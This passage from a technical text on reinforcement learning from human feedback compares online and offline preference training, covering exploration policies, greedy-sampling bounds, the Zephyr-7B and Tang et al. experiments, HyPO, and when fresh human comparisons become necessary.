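1. Fit the reward model to all comparisons so far, recorded and new.
2. Compute the Gibbs policy for this reward, without subtracting anything for uncertainty. This is the main policy.
3. Choose a second policy whose responses will make a useful contrast.
4. For each of m prompts, draw one response from each policy and have a person choose the better one.
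5. Add these choices to the data and start the next round.

At the end, the developers use a validation set to pick the best main policy from all the rounds. The second policy only has to produce informative comparisons, so it may perform badly itself. Xiong and colleagues give two ways to choose it.

Option I uses π0 as the second policy. It suits projects whose recorded comparisons already cover the features that distinguish the best policy from π0. As the main policy improves, the new pairs increasingly contrast good responses with π0's, which is where the reward model's accuracy matters most. The guarantee for Option I still depends on the coverage of the recorded data, and it assumes about as many recorded comparisons as new ones. The LLaMA 2 project met this condition in practice, with about 1.5 million recorded comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

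Option II is for projects without good recorded data. It uses Γ, the uncertainty that pessimism subtracts from a reward, for the opposite purpose. The second policy is the one whose reward relative to the main policy is most uncertain, subject to

η · KL(second policy ‖ main policy) ≤ Γ(main policy, second policy)

The left side is the penalty for moving away from the main policy, and the right side measures how much there is to learn. For example, if few comparisons so far have included a worked example, the second policy will write more responses that include one. As people judge these responses, Γ shrinks and the second policy has to stay closer to the main one.

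Theorem 3 in the paper covers Option II. It guarantees that one of the main policies comes within ε of the best possible J after about

d² / (γ²ε²)

comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is again the number of features, and 1/γ is the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B) from Theorem 1. The formula has no term for coverage, so the method can start without any recorded data. For d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, it means 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons each. Halving ε would make each round four times as large but would not add rounds. With 1,000 features there would be over 9,000 rounds, so the theorem shows how the cost grows but is not a practical schedule.

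Like pessimism, Option II needs an estimate of Γ, and developers use rough substitutes for this estimate. According to Xiong and colleagues, the Claude team compared responses from models saved at different points in training, and the LLaMA 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Both methods produce responses that differ from each other, but not necessarily the ones that would be most informative to compare.

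### Is exploration necessary?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that the second policy does not have to seek uncertainty, even without recorded data. Its online algorithm is Option I with one comparison per round, between a response from the Gibbs policy for the current reward estimate and a response from π0. The total shortfall in J over T rounds grows only like log T. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T, the usual rate without a KL penalty, by about 32.

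The proof relies on two effects of the penalty:

1. As in the offline case, a reward error of Δ lowers J by at most the average of Δ²/η. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to Δ itself.
2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no Gibbs policy makes a response more than e^(1/η) times as likely as it is under π0. Any response that matters to the best policy will therefore turn up among π0's responses eventually.

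Greedy sampling can take a long time to find an excellent response that the reward model underrates. The bound contains this same factor of e^(1/η), which is about 22,000 at η = 0.1. Suppose π0 writes an excellent response once in 22,000 times, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response. At η = 0.1, the best policy would give that response half the time. If the reward model scores it no higher than the rest, greedy sampling will include it in only about one pair in 11,000. Option II could find it sooner if the response has features that are rare in the data.

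The number of comparisons needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to 1/ε for the greedy method and 1/ε² in Theorem 3. Leaving other factors aside, 22,000/ε is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is below 1/22,000. The result therefore does not show that exploration is useless at the η Xiong and colleagues use. It also assumes that the class of reward models contains the true reward, that the learner can fit the reward and compute the Gibbs policy exactly, and that each task is a single response. The paper's simulations used six possible responses and η = 1, where the extra factor is small, but greedy sampling still did slightly worse than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

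Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, asks the easier question of whether the reward model ranks the best response first. The probabilities of all other responses don't matter. Kang also drops the contrasting policy, so both responses in a pair come from the current policy. The total loss from wrong top choices then stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. A reward model that ranks the wrong response first predicts people's choices less accurately, so the chance that it still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

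Kang assumes that the class contains the true reward and that, under every reward in the class, the best response beats all others by a fixed margin. Such a margin is implausible for text, where changing "cannot" to "can't" hardly affects the reward. The limit can also be enormous because it contains a factor of e^(8B/η), where B is now the largest distance of any reward from π0's average. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at η = 1 and over 10³⁴ at η = 0.1. Kang's simulation gave much better results, with almost no wrong top choices by round 100, but it had only six possible responses and η was never below a third.

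Kang proves a similar result for a fixed set of comparisons between π0's responses. Under these assumptions, finding the best response does not require new comparisons, although it may require very many recorded ones if π0 rarely generates that response.

### Online GSHF and DAgger

Like DAgger, online GSHF collects feedback on the current learner's output and refits to all the data gathered so far. Both guarantee only that at least one round produces a good policy. They differ in the feedback they use and the length of the task.

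| | DAgger | Online GSHF |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert sees | A state the learner reached | Two responses to one prompt |
| What the expert supplies | The right action | A choice between the two |
| Decisions per task | H | 1 |
| What each round refits | The policy | The reward model, which determines the next policy |
| Where variety comes from | The expert may take some of the turns | A second policy writes half of the responses |

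A DAgger expert can show the learner an action it would never have tried. If a coding agent searches the wrong file, the expert names the right one. In a comparison, the person can only choose between the outputs of the two policies. If both attempts at a fix fail, the person picks the less bad one, and the right fix stays unknown until one of the policies produces it. GSHF therefore needs a way to explore, while DAgger mostly does not.

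DAgger and GSHF also face different kinds of distribution shift. In DAgger, an early mistake changes the states that follow, which is why recoverability matters. In GSHF, the policy changes the responses but not the prompts, and the reward model has to judge text unlike the text it was trained on. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual argument for interaction, that learners see their mistakes and learn to recover, does not obviously apply to a language model that cannot delete tokens it has already generated.

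A coding agent can undo an edit in a later turn, so it can learn to recover from mistakes. But it would learn little about how to do this from a single choice between two complete 50-turn runs.

### Three rounds with Zephyr-7B

Xiong and colleagues tested the online method on Zephyr-SFT-beta, a 7-billion-parameter assistant. The model and the benchmark are now old, but the experiment shows what repeated rounds can do and how they can mislead. In each of three rounds, the team generated contrasting responses with best-of-8 sampling and compared them using a reward model, UltraRM-13B, instead of people. They then trained the assistant with DPO on all the comparisons so far.

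They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. A version of GPT-4 both wrote the competing answers and judged which was better. The main score is a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The online model's win rate overtook those of offline DPO and RAFT in the second round and reached 24.17% after the third.

Without the length correction, the win rate was 30.49%. The 6-point difference suggests that part of the apparent progress came from longer answers. Xiong and colleagues suspect that UltraRM-13B also gives longer answers higher scores, in which case each round of training would have reinforced length again. In their smaller 3B experiment, the average response length also grew, from 161 to 263 over three rounds.

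The higher score of 34.79% in the paper's introduction does correct for length. But that model also had a stronger reward model, a filtered set of prompts and extra prompts written by ChatGPT, so the score does not measure the effect of the online rounds alone. The comparison with offline DPO does not isolate that effect either, because the offline model learned from responses written by other models. No person judged any of the new pairs, so the experiment shows the value of new responses scored by a fixed judge, not the value of new human judgments.

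### Better results from the same judgements

Other researchers have compared online and offline training while keeping the human data the same. In these studies, "online" means that the policy keeps writing new responses and a fixed model, trained on the recorded comparisons, judges them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough of these tests. It used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model instead of people to label recorded pairs of responses. The offline method trained a policy directly on these labels. The online method first trained a smaller model on them, then used that model to label the policy's new responses.

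The online and offline methods used the same loss, which is related to DPO's. On all four datasets, the online policy was generally better than an offline policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and the best online result was higher than the best offline one. Better tuning of the online method does not explain the gap, because the team tried only one setting for it and many for the offline method. However, they did not equalise computation, and online training uses more.

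They then tested five possible explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Save every pair from the online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chat data |
| The recorded responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at judging pairs | Compare accuracy at judging with the quality of writing | Little correlation |
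| The loss is at fault | Fine-tune on the better response of each pair | The gap remained, except on chat data |
| The policies are too small | Use up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, because the policy goes through the same updates. In random order, the pairs lose most of their value, although a little shuffling does no harm. A pair's value seems to depend on whether it contains responses the policy would write at that point in training. This explanation is incomplete, because with the simpler fine-tuning loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training.

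*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) offers a theoretical reason for the gap. DPO's loss can't rule out the policy that gives the false answer 90% of the time. A few of that policy's own responses would reveal the problem without any human judgement, because nearly all of them would be an answer that π0 gives once in 1,000 times. Standard RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the policy's own responses. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned reward has absolute value at most R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from π0 is at most 2R/η. The recorded data then need to cover only policies within that bound, whereas DPO needs them to cover every policy. The bound can still be large, for example 20 when R = 1 and η = 0.1.

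HyPO trains on the recorded pairs as DPO does, but also has the policy write new responses and uses them, without labels or scores, to calculate a KL penalty. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, which is less convincing because results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. HyPO still won less often than PPO, which also scores the new responses with a reward model, so better control of the KL divergence explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

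Scoring new responses helps, which is surprising because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own responses add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF ends with the same policy as DPO, which uses no separate reward model, if the reward models and policies can express exactly the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

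Like Xiong and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues attribute the real gap to judging a response being simpler than writing one. They add that once the reward model has learned a simple rule for judging, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that do well under some such rule, whereas DPO has to search through all policies. In their summarisation experiments, they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they tested, such as better control of the KL divergence, though they could not rule those out as partial causes. Theorem 3 is consistent with this explanation, since the number of comparisons it requires depends on the complexity of the reward and not on the size of the language model.

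### When new human judgements matter

Much of the advantage of online RLHF therefore needs only new responses, not new human comparisons. The 3B experiment supports this, since pseudo-labels achieved much of the gain that new comparisons did. The exact share is uncertain and probably depends on how far training goes.

Tang and colleagues measured how often their smaller judge agreed with the golden model during an online run. Agreement fell as the policy moved away from the recorded responses. The policy's quality rose and then declined as its KL divergence grew. More responses cannot fix this, because the same judge labels them and repeats its mistakes. New responses are probably enough for the early improvement, but new human judgements become necessary once the judge is unreliable on the policy's responses.

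None of these experiments used new judgements from people. Annotators are less consistent than the golden model and UltraRM-13B, so each of their comparisons may help less than the experiments suggest. But each may also help more, because people can notice faults shared by every model trained on the old comparisons. Xiong and colleagues cite human evaluations in which the weekly rounds for Claude and LLaMA 2 brought significant improvements, but each round added new responses as well as new judgements.

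Developers can use a fairly small sample to check whether they need new human comparisons. If annotators judge 200 pairs of responses from the latest policy, the reward model's rate of agreement with them has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If this rate is clearly lower than on the original data, further training on the reward model's scores is risky, even if the scores are still rising.
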